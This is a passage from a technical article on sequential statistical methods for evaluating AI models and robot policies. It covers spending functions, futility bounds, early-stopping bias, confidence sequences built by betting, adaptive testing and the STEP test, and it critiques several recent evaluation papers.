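By this formula, the evaluator can spend 1.5% by item 100 of 500, 2.6% by item 200 and the full 5% by item 500. If the first look slips to item 230, the function allows 2.9% there and leaves 2.1% for later. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that researchers can change the number and timing of looks during a trial if they specified the function beforehand. But they must not move a look because the results so far seem promising, since that would bring back the problem of peeking.

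The choice between early and late spending depends on which conclusion the evaluator wants to reach quickly. One trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir/ritonavir used both kinds. Its protocol, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, set a Pocock-type bound of 2.37 for harm and an O'Brien–Fleming-type bound of 4.33 for benefit, both for a quarter of the way through the trial. An evaluator replacing a deployed model could likewise stop early on moderate evidence that the new model is worse, but require strong evidence before announcing early that it is better.

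The timing of looks also affects the saving. He, Cro and Billot (2025), in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, cite earlier work that found the best time for a single interim look is after about 50% of the data with Pocock-type spending and about 67% with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending. They regard four to eight interim looks as practical.

### Stopping for futility

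Efficacy bounds save no items when two models are equal, so most designs add a second set of bounds for stopping when a test is unlikely to show a difference. Suppose that, after 300 of the 500 items, a new model is two items behind the old one. To be declared better under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it would have to finish 21 items ahead. Even if it is truly 5 percentage points better, the chance of that is only about 2%, so the evaluator has little reason to run the last 200 items.

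A futility bound can be binding or non-binding. If it is binding, the evaluator must stop when the results cross it. This ends some comparisons that would have become false positives, so the designer can lower the efficacy bounds slightly. If the evaluator continues anyway, the false-positive rate can exceed 5%. With a non-binding bound, the designer calculates the efficacy bounds as if there were no futility rule, so the evaluator can ignore the bound without pushing the false-positive rate above 5%. Non-binding bounds are the sensible choice when a manager might insist on finishing the benchmark.

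Futility stopping cannot add false positives if designers set the efficacy bounds as though no test will stop for futility, but it does add false negatives, because some good models score poorly early on. In the A/B testing simulations, stopping for futility without adjusting the design pushed power well below its 80% target. Designers control this with a beta-spending function, which divides the permitted false-negative rate among the looks, as an alpha-spending function does for false positives.

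The choice of function can change whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) replayed a multiple myeloma trial under several designs, using the hazard ratio, which is below 1 when patients on the new treatment do better. The O'Brien–Fleming version needed 702 patients. It would have continued after its second look, where the hazard ratio was 0.87, just below the futility limit of 0.88. The Pocock version needed 838 patients. It would have stopped at its second look, where the hazard ratio was 0.88, above a stricter limit of 0.85. Nearly equal hazard ratios led to opposite decisions, which is a good reason to choose the bounds before seeing any data.

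### Why early winners look too good

Adjusted bounds control how often an evaluator declares a false winner, but they do not make the winner's measured lead accurate. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that a stopping rule tends to end a trial at a "random high", when more data would probably have brought the estimate closer to the truth.

Suppose one model in the 500-item comparison is truly 5 points better. With Pocock's bounds, it has about a one in ten chance of winning at the first look, which requires a lead of at least 11 points. When it does win there, its lead averages about 13 points. An evaluator who stops at that look picks the right model but overstates its advantage by a factor of more than two.

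Tarima and Flournoy (2019), in *Effect of Interim Adaptations in Group Sequential Designs*, measured the bias by simulating a Pocock design with two looks 100,000 times. When the true effect was 0.218 standard deviations, half of the runs crossed the bound at the first look, and their estimates averaged about 0.298, or 37% too high. The estimates from the runs that continued averaged 0.178, or 18% too low. Across all runs, the average estimate was only about 9% too high, so most of the 37% overestimate comes from considering only the runs that stopped early.

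Real trials show the same pattern. The protocol *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* (2013) puts the average overestimate of relative benefit in trials stopped early at about 30%. A review by Montori and colleagues, summarised in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, covered 143 trials that stopped early for benefit after recruiting, on average, 63% of the planned patients. The median reduction in relative risk was 47%, and trials with fewer outcome events reported larger effects. Part of that association arises because a small trial can cross its stopping bound only if the apparent effect is large. Because the true effect in a real trial is unknown, Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known effects, selected those that crossed their stopping bounds, and compared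 the apparent benefit with the real one.

Correcting the estimate afterwards can make it less accurate. Tarima and Flournoy tried an estimator that accounts for when the trial stopped. In runs that ended at the first look, the estimate went from too high to too low and varied so much that its mean squared error was about ten times that of the uncorrected estimate. An evaluator who needs a publishable figure for the winner can instead test it on items that were not used in deciding when to stop.

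### Arviv et al.: a leaderboard of 206 models

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research applied group-sequential testing to AI benchmarks in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026). They used stored answers on six datasets from the Open VLM Leaderboard, given by 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The language model Llama 3.1 8B scored the answers. The six datasets contain about 14,400 examples in total, and a model's overall score is the unweighted average of its dataset scores.

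Each evaluation began with 600 examples, 100 from each dataset, and continued in batches of 100 with a Pocock spending function. After each batch, the evaluator could apply any mixture of six stopping rules:

| Rule | Stop when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | the difference between two models is significant |
| Equivalence | the difference lies within a margin too small to matter |
| Precision | the confidence interval is narrow enough |
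| Threshold | the model is confidently above or below a set score |
| Futility | a worthwhile difference has become unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | further examples would barely narrow the interval |

Failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator should stop for equivalence only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. An interval from −6 to +7 contains zero, but it shows only that the test was too small.

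In the main result, stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the examples. Reaching ±3 points took about 15% of the full set, ±2 about 30%, and ±1.5 about half. The diminishing-returns rule saved 44% of the examples and lost only 0.132 points of precision.

Extra examples help little in the second half because the small datasets run out first. HallusionBench has 951 examples and MMBench has 7,299, but each contributes a sixth of the final score. Once the evaluator has used all of HallusionBench, more MMBench questions don't reduce the uncertainty about the model's HallusionBench score.

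Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the 50 highest-ranked and stopped each comparison when the difference became significant. For pairs more than 2 points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically went through every example without reaching significance, as did about 24% of all pairs. Adding an equivalence margin of 2 points let many comparisons between the closest pairs stop early, with the two models judged practically equal.

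Savings were smaller in settings closer to a real decision. Ranking five models from the top 15 took 60% of the examples. Deciding whether a new model was at least 2 points better than an old one took 63%. Screening out models below 60 points and measuring the rest to ±2 took 30%, and removed 86 models early. Without the screening, measuring to ±2 took 50%, more than the 30% the paper reports elsewhere for the same precision.

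### How much of the saving is due to sequential testing?

The 80% saving is relative to running everything. An evaluator who knows beforehand that ±2.5 points is enough could instead run a fixed sample of about 1,540 trials, spread evenly over the six datasets, and analyse it once. The sequential run used about 2,880. Arviv and colleagues also warn that samples of 1,000 or fewer often leave an uncertainty of more than ±5.5 points, but 1,000 examples spread evenly over the six datasets and analysed once give at most ±3.1.

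The extra width probably comes largely from looking at the data so often. Going from 600 examples to 14,400 in batches of 100 allows 139 looks, far more than the four to eight that He and colleagues consider practical in trials. Larger batches would have made each interval narrower. Frequent looks help the evaluator little when the goal is a precision target, because the number of examples needed can be estimated fairly well in advance.

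The case for sequential testing is stronger in pairwise comparisons, because nobody knows beforehand how far apart two models are. Arviv and colleagues compared their sequential test with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs and the fixed test 55%, but the sequential test could use up to 14,400 examples, twelve times as many. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the fixed method, a bootstrap, is statistically more powerful for the same number of examples. A single test of the whole benchmark would therefore probably have separated at least as many pairs as the sequential test did. The advantage of the sequential test is that it achieves roughly that performance with fewer examples for the easy pairs. A fairer comparison would have given the fixed test the same number of examples as the sequential test used on average, but the paper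 does not report one.

Arviv and colleagues add that users can't see the failures of the fixed approach. That is true of users who read only the two scores, but anyone who calculates the bootstrap interval can see that it includes zero.

The error rate also needs an adjustment for making many comparisons at once, which the paper leaves out. Each comparison has its own 5% chance of a false winner, and fifty models form 1,225 pairs. Five models form only ten pairs, but dividing the 5% equally among them would still require about 70% more examples per comparison in an ordinary test with 80% power. This correction would reduce the reported savings for rankings.

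The method also treats examples as independent. HallusionBench asks 1,129 questions about 346 images, so a model that misreads one image may get three questions wrong as a result. If answers about the same image have a correlation of 0.3, three such answers carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if the answers were independent is too narrow.

Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) point out in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* that when questions are sampled without replacement from a fixed benchmark, a model's average is known exactly once it has answered them all. Someone who cares only about the leaderboard score then has no sampling uncertainty left, yet Arviv and colleagues still report an interval of about ±1.35 points. Their interval makes sense only for performance on similar questions beyond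 the benchmark.

Finally, the evaluator has to set the number of looks in advance. The paper's claim that a user can stop for any reason and keep the guarantees holds at a planned look, since stopping early without declaring a winner cannot create a false one. It does not hold if the evaluator reaches the planned end, finds a p-value of 0.06 and adds another 2,000 examples. Spending functions make the timing of looks flexible but still require a planned maximum. An evaluator who doesn't want to set a maximum needs an anytime-valid method.

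### Finding the best of many models

An evaluator often does not need to compare every pair of models. A company choosing one model from 20 does not need to know precisely how the 14th and 15th compare. Statisticians call the problem of finding the best option best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Each model is an arm, and each trial is a pull that costs money and produces a score.

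Successive Rejects, published in 2010, is one of the simplest solutions. The evaluator fixes a total budget, gives every model the same number of items, drops the one with the lowest average, gives the survivors more items, and repeats until one is left. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, kept this procedure and changed only when the eliminations happen. For five models and 1,000 trials in total, the two schedules are approximately:

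| Models remaining | Items per model before the next rejection (original) | Items per model before the next rejection (revised) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112 | 57 |
| 4 | 140 | 81 |
| 3 | 187 | 136 |
| 2 | 280 | 363 |

Testing all five models equally would give each 200 items. The revised schedule gives each of the two finalists 363, because the last comparison is usually the hardest. In theory, it does much better than the original in the worst case when there are many models. But Khair and Komiyama also found cases where dropping models so early made the results worse, because a good model that does badly by chance on its first 57 items is eliminated permanently.

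The guarantee differs from those of Wald and Pocock. In their tests the evaluator chooses the error rate, and the data determine how many trials it takes. In Successive Rejects the evaluator chooses the number of trials, and the error rate depends on how close the models are, which nobody knows. For two finalists with independent right-or-wrong scores, Khair and Komiyama's bound on the chance of rejecting the better one simplifies to

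exp(−m Δ²)

where m is the number of items per finalist and Δ is the true gap in accuracy. With 363 items, the bound is 2.7% for a gap of 10 points, 40% for 5 points and 96% for 1 point. The last figure promises nothing, since a coin toss would do better. The procedure still names a winner in every case, and nothing in its output tells the evaluator which of these situations applies. Arviv and colleagues make a similar objection to best-arm methods, which they say often exhaust the budget before reaching the desired reliability.

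Comparing models takes fewer questions when they all answer the same ones. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called Synchronized Successive Rejects, or SySRs. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a hard batch lowers all their scores but leaves the differences between them largely unchanged. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If they answer separate questions, the difference between their scores on a single question each has a variance of 0.42. If they answer the same questions and disagree on 20% of them, the variance is 0.20, so the evaluator needs fewer than half as many questions for the same precision.

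SySRs has no settings to tune, and its error bound improves as the models become more similar. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every other method tested. According to the ICML 2026 summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, it cuts the cost of finding the best model by up to a factor of three. It is still a fixed-budget method, so the evaluator has to guess how much testing is enough.

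Other methods change the allocation more often than once per elimination. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, studied human evaluation of translation systems, where annotators' time is the main expense. One of their rules chooses the next system to test with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader is five times as likely to be chosen as the system in fifth place. They assume at first that the items come in an unbiased order, because otherwise a system tested only on a difficult opening batch would look worse than one tested on more items. Tolochinsky and colleagues predict the uncollected scores, then correct for errors in the predictions. Their method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. UCB-E is a standard method that always tests the model with the highest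 plausible score. They could measure the 95% success rate only because they had complete results to check against.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop. For each model, the rule weighs the price of another batch against the chance that the batch will reveal a better choice. Testing ends when the most attractive option is a model that has already completed the benchmark, which typically happened after spending 1% to 10% of the cost of a full evaluation. Unlike SySRs, the rule accounts for price differences between models. It balances cost against the quality of the chosen model, but does not limit the probability of choosing wrongly. An evaluator who also has to show that the winner is better than the runner-up can hold back some items and use them for a group-sequential test between the two.

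## Question banks: intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

A group-sequential test needs a planned maximum number of items. An evaluator running a new model through a large question bank may prefer to set no maximum, watch the interval around the score, and stop once it is narrow enough. Doing this with ordinary 95% intervals is another form of peeking. Anytime-valid methods keep their guarantee whenever the evaluator stops. Many work by treating a statistical test as a series of bets.

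### Testing by betting

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model answers at most 50% of questions correctly. An evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each question, bets 40% of the current total, at even odds, that the model will answer correctly. A correct answer multiplies the total by 1.4, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.6. The expected total stays at $1 if the model's accuracy is exactly 50%, because the bet is then fair, and shrinks if the accuracy is lower. A large total is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

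In this example, the model gets questions 3, 7 and 13 wrong and the rest right:

| Questions asked | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $1.18 |
| 7 | 5 | $1.94 |
| 12 | 10 | $10.41 |
| 13 | 10 | $6.25 |
| 16 | 13 | $17.14 |
| 17 | 14 | $24.00 |

According to Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null hypothesis is true. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the total reaches $20. The expected total is still at most $1, so no more than one test in 20 can end with $20 or more. In the example, the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis after question 17 with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. If the total had stayed low, the evaluator could have kept asking questions indefinitely under the same guarantee.

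Statisticians call the running total an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, defines it as a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the evaluator stops. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with 100 looks at the data and no real effect. Checking an ordinary test at every look gives a false positive in more than a third of such studies. A test based on betting gave one in 2.2%, well below the permitted 5%, but a test this cautious usually needs more data to detect a real effect.

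The size of the bet affects the speed of the test but not its validity. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, betting 40% of the total on each question makes the total grow fastest, and it reaches $20 after about 36 questions. If the true accuracy is 60%, the total typically shrinks slowly with 40% bets, so the test may never reject the null hypothesis. With 20% bets, it would reach $20 in about 150 questions. The evaluator can change the bet as results come in, provided they set it before seeing the next answer.

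The multipliers from the 40% bet are also likelihood ratios. A correct answer is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable at 70% accuracy as at 50%, and a wrong one is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as probable. The evaluator is in effect running Wald's test of 50% against 70% without its lower bound.

### From bets to a confidence sequence

To estimate the accuracy, the evaluator can use the same answers to bet against every possible value at once. For each candidate accuracy m, an answer multiplies the total by

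1 + λ(x − m)

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive λ is a bet that the accuracy is above m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. (The earlier example had m = 0.5 and λ = 0.8.) The evaluator can split the starting dollar between the two directions, and discards a candidate once the total against it reaches $20. The remaining candidates form the interval. Bets against the true accuracy are fair, so the chance of ever discarding it is at most 5%.

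The resulting series of intervals is a confidence sequence. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The betting version comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). Another approach combines fixed-sample bounds for different sample sizes. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) describes this as arguably the simplest construction.

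One easy version spreads the starting dollar evenly over all the accuracies the model might have, and bets each part as if that accuracy were the true one. After n questions with s correct answers, the evaluator keeps every m for which

(n + 1) × P(exactly s correct answers, given m) > α

For a model that gets half its questions right, the 95% intervals are as follows:

| Questions | Fixed-sample interval | Confidence sequence |
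|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±15.5 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±7.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |

Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 385 questions with a fixed sample and about 1,260 with this confidence sequence. Other confidence sequences are narrower near the point where testing is expected to stop, but a common one is still about 55% wider there than the fixed-sample interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many questions for the same width.

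### Learning from earlier models

Records of how earlier models did on the same questions can make the intervals narrower. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses such records to predict the chance that a new model will answer each question correctly. The method represents each model and each question by a short list of numbers, and the prediction depends on how well the two lists match. A new model starts with the average of the earlier models' lists, and the method updates the new model's list after every answer.

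The predictions may be wrong, so each answer also corrects them. If the bank has N questions, and the evaluator draws question i with probability qᵢ and gets the result xᵢ, the estimate from that draw is

average prediction + (xᵢ − pᵢ) / (N qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the prediction for that question. Suppose the predictions average 70% and every question is equally likely to be drawn. If the prediction for the chosen question is 90%, a correct answer gives an estimate of 80% and a wrong one gives −20%. Single estimates can be absurd, but their expected value is the model's true accuracy on the bank, however bad the predictions are. Good predictions make the estimates vary less.

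The evaluator can reduce the variation further by asking questions more often when their outcomes are uncertain. In the ideal case, the probability of drawing a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted success rate, so a question at 50% comes up 1.7 times as often as one at 90%. Wu and colleagues combine this rule with one that favours questions likely to improve the predictions, especially early on.

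They fitted the predictions to about 2,200 models and tested the method on 2,200 later ones. With complete records for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,000 questions, the method needed 1,500 questions to produce an interval as narrow as uniform sampling would with 7,515. This fivefold gain is partly due to a weak baseline. The uniform method selects each question independently and divides the number of correct answers by the planned sample size, even if the actual size differs. For a model with 30% accuracy, an ordinary average over a fixed number of questions would have 30% less variance, which would reduce the gain to about 3.5. The method was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best of several alternatives that also used the records, which is a more informative comparison.

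The interval is approximately valid, and only at the planned number of questions. Wu and colleagues show why an exact guarantee is difficult. With 1,200 questions, an interval from one standard inequality would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

### Hsu and Shekhar: stopping after any question

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same predictions to build a confidence sequence and compares two methods of betting against a candidate accuracy. One method applies the formula 1 + λ(x − m) to the corrected estimate instead of the raw answer.

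The other uses a likelihood ratio. To bet against m, the evaluator adjusts the predictions to average m while keeping them as hard as possible to distinguish from the originals. After each answer, the evaluator multiplies the total by the answer's probability under the original predictions divided by its probability under the adjusted ones. Hsu and Shekhar call this approach reverse information projection.

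Suppose the predicted chance of a correct answer is 90% for half the questions and 50% for the other half, for an average of 70%. To test whether the true average is 60%, the evaluator lowers the predictions to about 82% and 38%. A correct answer to an easy question then multiplies the total by 1.09, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.57. For a hard question, the multipliers are 1.33 and 0.80. If the original predictions are correct, no other valid bet has a higher expected growth rate when questions are drawn the same way.

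Hsu and Shekhar also propose a rule for choosing the next question. The interval narrows only when the evaluator rejects a candidate value at one end. The rule therefore sets each question's probability of being drawn so that, of the bets against the two ends, the slower-growing one grows as fast as possible.

This rule can backfire when the evaluator bets on the corrected estimate. The correction divides by the probability of drawing the question, so a rarely drawn question can produce an extreme estimate. The evaluator must therefore keep bets small enough that the total cannot become negative. When all questions are equally likely to be drawn, the largest bet size λ allowed against a candidate value of 50% is 0.67. In the main experiments, the rule guarantees each question only a twentieth of that equal probability, which lowers the limit to 0.05.

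Those experiments used 500 questions and five kinds of simulated new model. The earlier models averaged 26%.

| New model | Average accuracy | Similarity to earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 25% | High |
| Weaker | 16% | Similar pattern of easy and hard questions |
| Much stronger | 94% | Similar pattern, very different level |
| From another family | 42% | Different pattern |
| Hand-built mixture | 83% | Different pattern and level |

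Each run stopped when the full width of the interval shrank to a target between 5 and 15 points, or after 500 draws. Hsu and Shekhar plot the average stopping times but don't tabulate them. As a rough guide, the simple confidence sequence described earlier, which uses no predictions, needs about 290 questions to reach a width of 10 points for a model at 94% accuracy and 1,260 for one at 50%, so the second model would reach the 500-draw limit first.

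No method of choosing questions was best for all five models. The simplest combination, drawing questions uniformly and betting on the corrected estimate, was competitive every time. Testing usually stopped sooner with the likelihood ratio when it used the true probabilities, but its intervals widened more when Hsu and Shekhar added errors to the predictions.

The method can draw the same question more than once, so 500 uniform draws from a bank of 500 questions cover only about 316 different ones. Asking all 500 once would give the exact score on the bank, so the method is better suited to much larger banks. In these experiments, the code tests only 400 candidate accuracies, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar warn does not generally produce a valid confidence sequence. The effect is probably small because the candidates are only 0.25 percentage points apart, but 16 runs per setting are too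 few to confirm 95% coverage.

*CELEUS* gives stopping times for much larger banks. It draws questions without repetition and uses a small language model to help predict the large model's errors. These are the median numbers of graded answers needed for a full width of 5 points:

| Benchmark | Size of bank | Standard betting method | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
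| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics of articles) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

A fixed sample would need at most about 1,540. CELEUS runs the tested model on the whole bank before choosing which answers to grade, so it reduces human grading but not model calls. The CELEUS paper also tests Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same answers to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In a simulation, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, compared with a stated rate of 5%.

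### Adaptive tests

Computerized exams, including some for licensing nurses and doctors, choose questions to match each candidate's ability. A correct answer generally leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. These exams rely on item response theory, which in a common form gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. A question's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Each step of the test uses the most informative remaining question, and testing can stop once the standard error is small enough.

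A question is most informative when the candidate has a 50% chance of getting it right. A question with discrimination a = 1 then contributes 0.25 units of Fisher information, compared with less than 0.05 when the chance is 95%. Reducing the standard error of the ability estimate to 0.3 takes about 44 questions at 50% or 234 at 95%.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow language models during training. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. In one demonstration, testing stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method also avoids most mislabelled questions, because they tend to discriminate poorly. A 100-question adaptive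 test on MMLU averaged 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar stopping rule, with a minimum and maximum test length, and reports tests about 90% shorter than full benchmarks.

The savings can be even larger with an exam bank. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. When testing stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, models answered 37 questions on average. Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise score. In simulations with a similar precision target, random selection needed 89 questions and adaptive selection 58.

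Zheng and colleagues also report that the short tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is surprising, because about half of the neighbouring pairs in the ranking differed by less than 0.05 in ability, far less than the standard error. Many of these pairs should have swapped places by chance, so evaluators should not expect perfect agreement from another test of this length.

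Adaptive testing also works with continuous scores, such as ratings of summaries or translations. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops when it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every pair of neighbouring models, or when the budget runs out. With a budget equivalent to 20 questions per model, the method used about 2% of the full evaluation. It was right in 99% of the comparisons it decided, but it left 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% using the full data. The 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately, so with five models the chance of at least one error could be about 18%.

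All of these tests require a calibrated question bank. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it takes about 70 model evaluations to recover the resources initially spent on calibration. Pilditch points out that new benchmarks may have no such bank, and that some safety tests require comprehensive coverage, which a short adaptive test does not provide.

### When the new model is unlike its predecessors

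The most informative questions for a new model may be ones that no calibration model answered correctly. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if the new model is stronger than all its predecessors, an adaptive test will soon reach these questions, but their estimated difficulties are effectively the same. The test then cannot rank them by difficulty, so developers need to recalibrate the bank as models improve. The medical exam had a related problem. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25. The adaptive test needed 73 questions for o1 and only 23 for some weaker models.

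A new model may also find different questions difficult from those that earlier models did. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their questions on three families of models and tested them on three others. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a fixed set of the most discriminating questions ranked the new models in roughly the reverse of the correct order. Adaptive selection did much better on the same benchmark, and across all the benchmarks its rankings had an average correlation of 0.76 with the correct ones, compared with 0.58 for random selection. Question difficulty therefore carried over fairly well between these families. But if the estimated difficulties are wrong for a particular model, its ability estimate can be wrong too, even when the standard error is small.

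Wrong predictions harm the other two methods less. They widen the interval in Wu and colleagues' method, but coverage stayed close to 95% for models of different ages and accuracies. The gain over uniform sampling was small when almost all the historical data were missing. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, predictions transferred from another benchmark improved efficiency by at most 32%. In Hsu and Shekhar's method, wrong predictions delay stopping, but the guarantee still holds whenever testing stops if the evaluator avoids the shortcut with candidate accuracies.

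These guarantees hold because the evaluator draws questions at random with known probabilities and can therefore correct for drawing some more often than others. In a standard adaptive test, the next question is always the most informative one, so the others have no chance of selection and this correction is impossible. An evaluator who needs both a quick ranking and a guaranteed interval could use an adaptive test for the ranking and a separate random sample for the interval.

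### One overall score or a score for every topic

Questions drawn uniformly from a bank measure accuracy on the bank's mixture of topics. Suppose coding makes up 10% of the bank but 40% of what users ask for. The simplest way to get a score that reflects use is to draw 40% of the questions from coding and build one confidence sequence from all the answers. If the draws follow the bank's mixture instead, each coding answer must count four times as much and every other answer two thirds as much. Large weights increase the range of possible results, so the evaluator has to make smaller bets and the interval narrows more slowly.

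Neither design gives a reliable interval for each topic. An evaluator who wants to report topics separately, or to change their weights later, needs a confidence sequence for each one. Hait calculates that when an evaluator compares two systems across J equally important topics by combining the separate intervals, the overall interval is at least √J times as wide as one from pooled data. Detecting the same difference therefore takes about J times as many trials. For a single overall average, sharper methods can combine the evidence from different topics without first building separate intervals.

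If the evaluator does need the separate intervals, drawing questions in proportion to the topics' weights is no longer the most efficient choice for the overall result. When trials cost the same and the intervals narrow at similar rates, each topic's number of trials should be proportional to its weight raised to the power 2/3. A topic with eight times the weight of another should then get four times as many trials.

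## Robot trials: computing the best stopping rule

A confidence sequence lets an evaluator keep testing indefinitely, but a robotics laboratory usually knows beforehand how many trials it can run. Someone has to put the objects back in place after every attempt, so comparisons between robots often have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. When the maximum is known and small, a computer can check every possible result and calculate whether another trial would be worth running. The standard method is backward induction, which starts from the last permitted trial and works back to the first.

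### A two-trial example

Suppose a robot completes a task either 20% or 60% of the time, and the evaluator considers the two rates equally likely at the start. The evaluator must decide which rate is correct. They lose 100 points for a wrong answer and 5 points for each trial, and they have time for at most two trials.

After two trials, the evaluator must stop and choose the more probable rate. After two successes, the 60% rate has a probability of 90%, so choosing it has an expected loss of 10. After one success and one failure, its probability is 60%, so choosing it has an expected loss of 40. After two failures, its probability is 20%, so the evaluator chooses the lower rate, with an expected loss of 20.

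One step earlier, if the first trial was a success, the 60% rate is 75% probable and stopping has an expected loss of 25. A second trial would succeed half the time, and the expected loss would be 10 after a success or 40 after a failure, which averages 25. Adding 5 for the trial itself makes 30, so the evaluator should stop. The second trial has no value here because the evaluator would choose the 60% rate whatever the result.

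If the first trial was a failure, the 60% rate has a probability of 33%, and stopping costs 33.3. A second trial would succeed a third of the time, so continuing costs 5 + (1/3 × 40) + (2/3 × 20) = 31.7, and the evaluator should continue.

The first trial has a 40% chance of success, so the expected cost of the whole plan is 5 + (0.4 × 25) + (0.6 × 31.7) = 34.

| Plan | Average trials | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected cost |
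|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| One trial | 1 | 30% | 35 |
| Two trials | 2 | 26% | 36 |
| Stop after a success, continue after a failure | 1.6 | 26% | 34 |

The best plan always gives the same answer as two fixed trials but skips the second when it can't change that answer. If a trial cost more than 6.67, the second would not be worth running even after a failure. The best action depends on how many trials remain. If up to three were allowed, an evaluator who had seen a failure and then a success should run the third, and the expected cost would fall slightly, to 33.4.

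The calculation stays manageable with more trials because the order of the results doesn't matter. With up to 50 trials of one robot, there are only 1,326 combinations of successes and trials to consider.

But this approach requires prior probabilities and a penalty for mistakes, and it minimises the average loss without limiting either error rate. In the example, a robot with a 20% success rate gets the higher rating 36% of the time. Researchers who want to claim that a new robot is better than an old one usually need a much lower false-positive rate, and need it to hold whatever the true success rates are.

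### How STEP decides when to stop

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with such a limit, called STEP. The test compares two policies, the trained programs that turn camera images and other sensor readings into a robot's movements. In each round, the evaluator runs the new policy and the baseline once each, and scores each trial as a success or failure. The null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the baseline.

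The ideal rule would solve this problem:

minimise (expected number of rounds) + c × (false-negative rate)

subject to a false-positive rate of at most α and at most N_max rounds

The constant c is the penalty for missing a real improvement. If c is very large, the best rule is to run all the rounds, as in a fixed-sample test. If c is close to zero, the best rule is to stop before the first round. An evaluator could then keep the false-positive rate at 5% by declaring a winner at random 5% of the time, though the power would also be 5%.

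STEP's state consists of the number of successes for each policy and the number of rounds so far. After 50 rounds, for example, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible pairs of success counts. STEP divides these pairs into three regions. In the reject region, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better. In the accept region, the evaluator stops and concludes that the baseline is better, using the same test with the policies swapped. In the continue region, which contains all the other pairs, the evaluator runs another round. If the pair is still in the continue region after the last permitted round, the test ends without a verdict.

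To control false positives, STEP has to allow for every pair of success rates at which the new policy is no better. The hardest cases are those where the two policies are equally good, so Snyder and colleagues checked about 100 shared success rates between 0 and 1. For each rate, a computer calculates the probability of reaching every possible score without having stopped earlier. The reject region must then satisfy the following limit at all of these rates:

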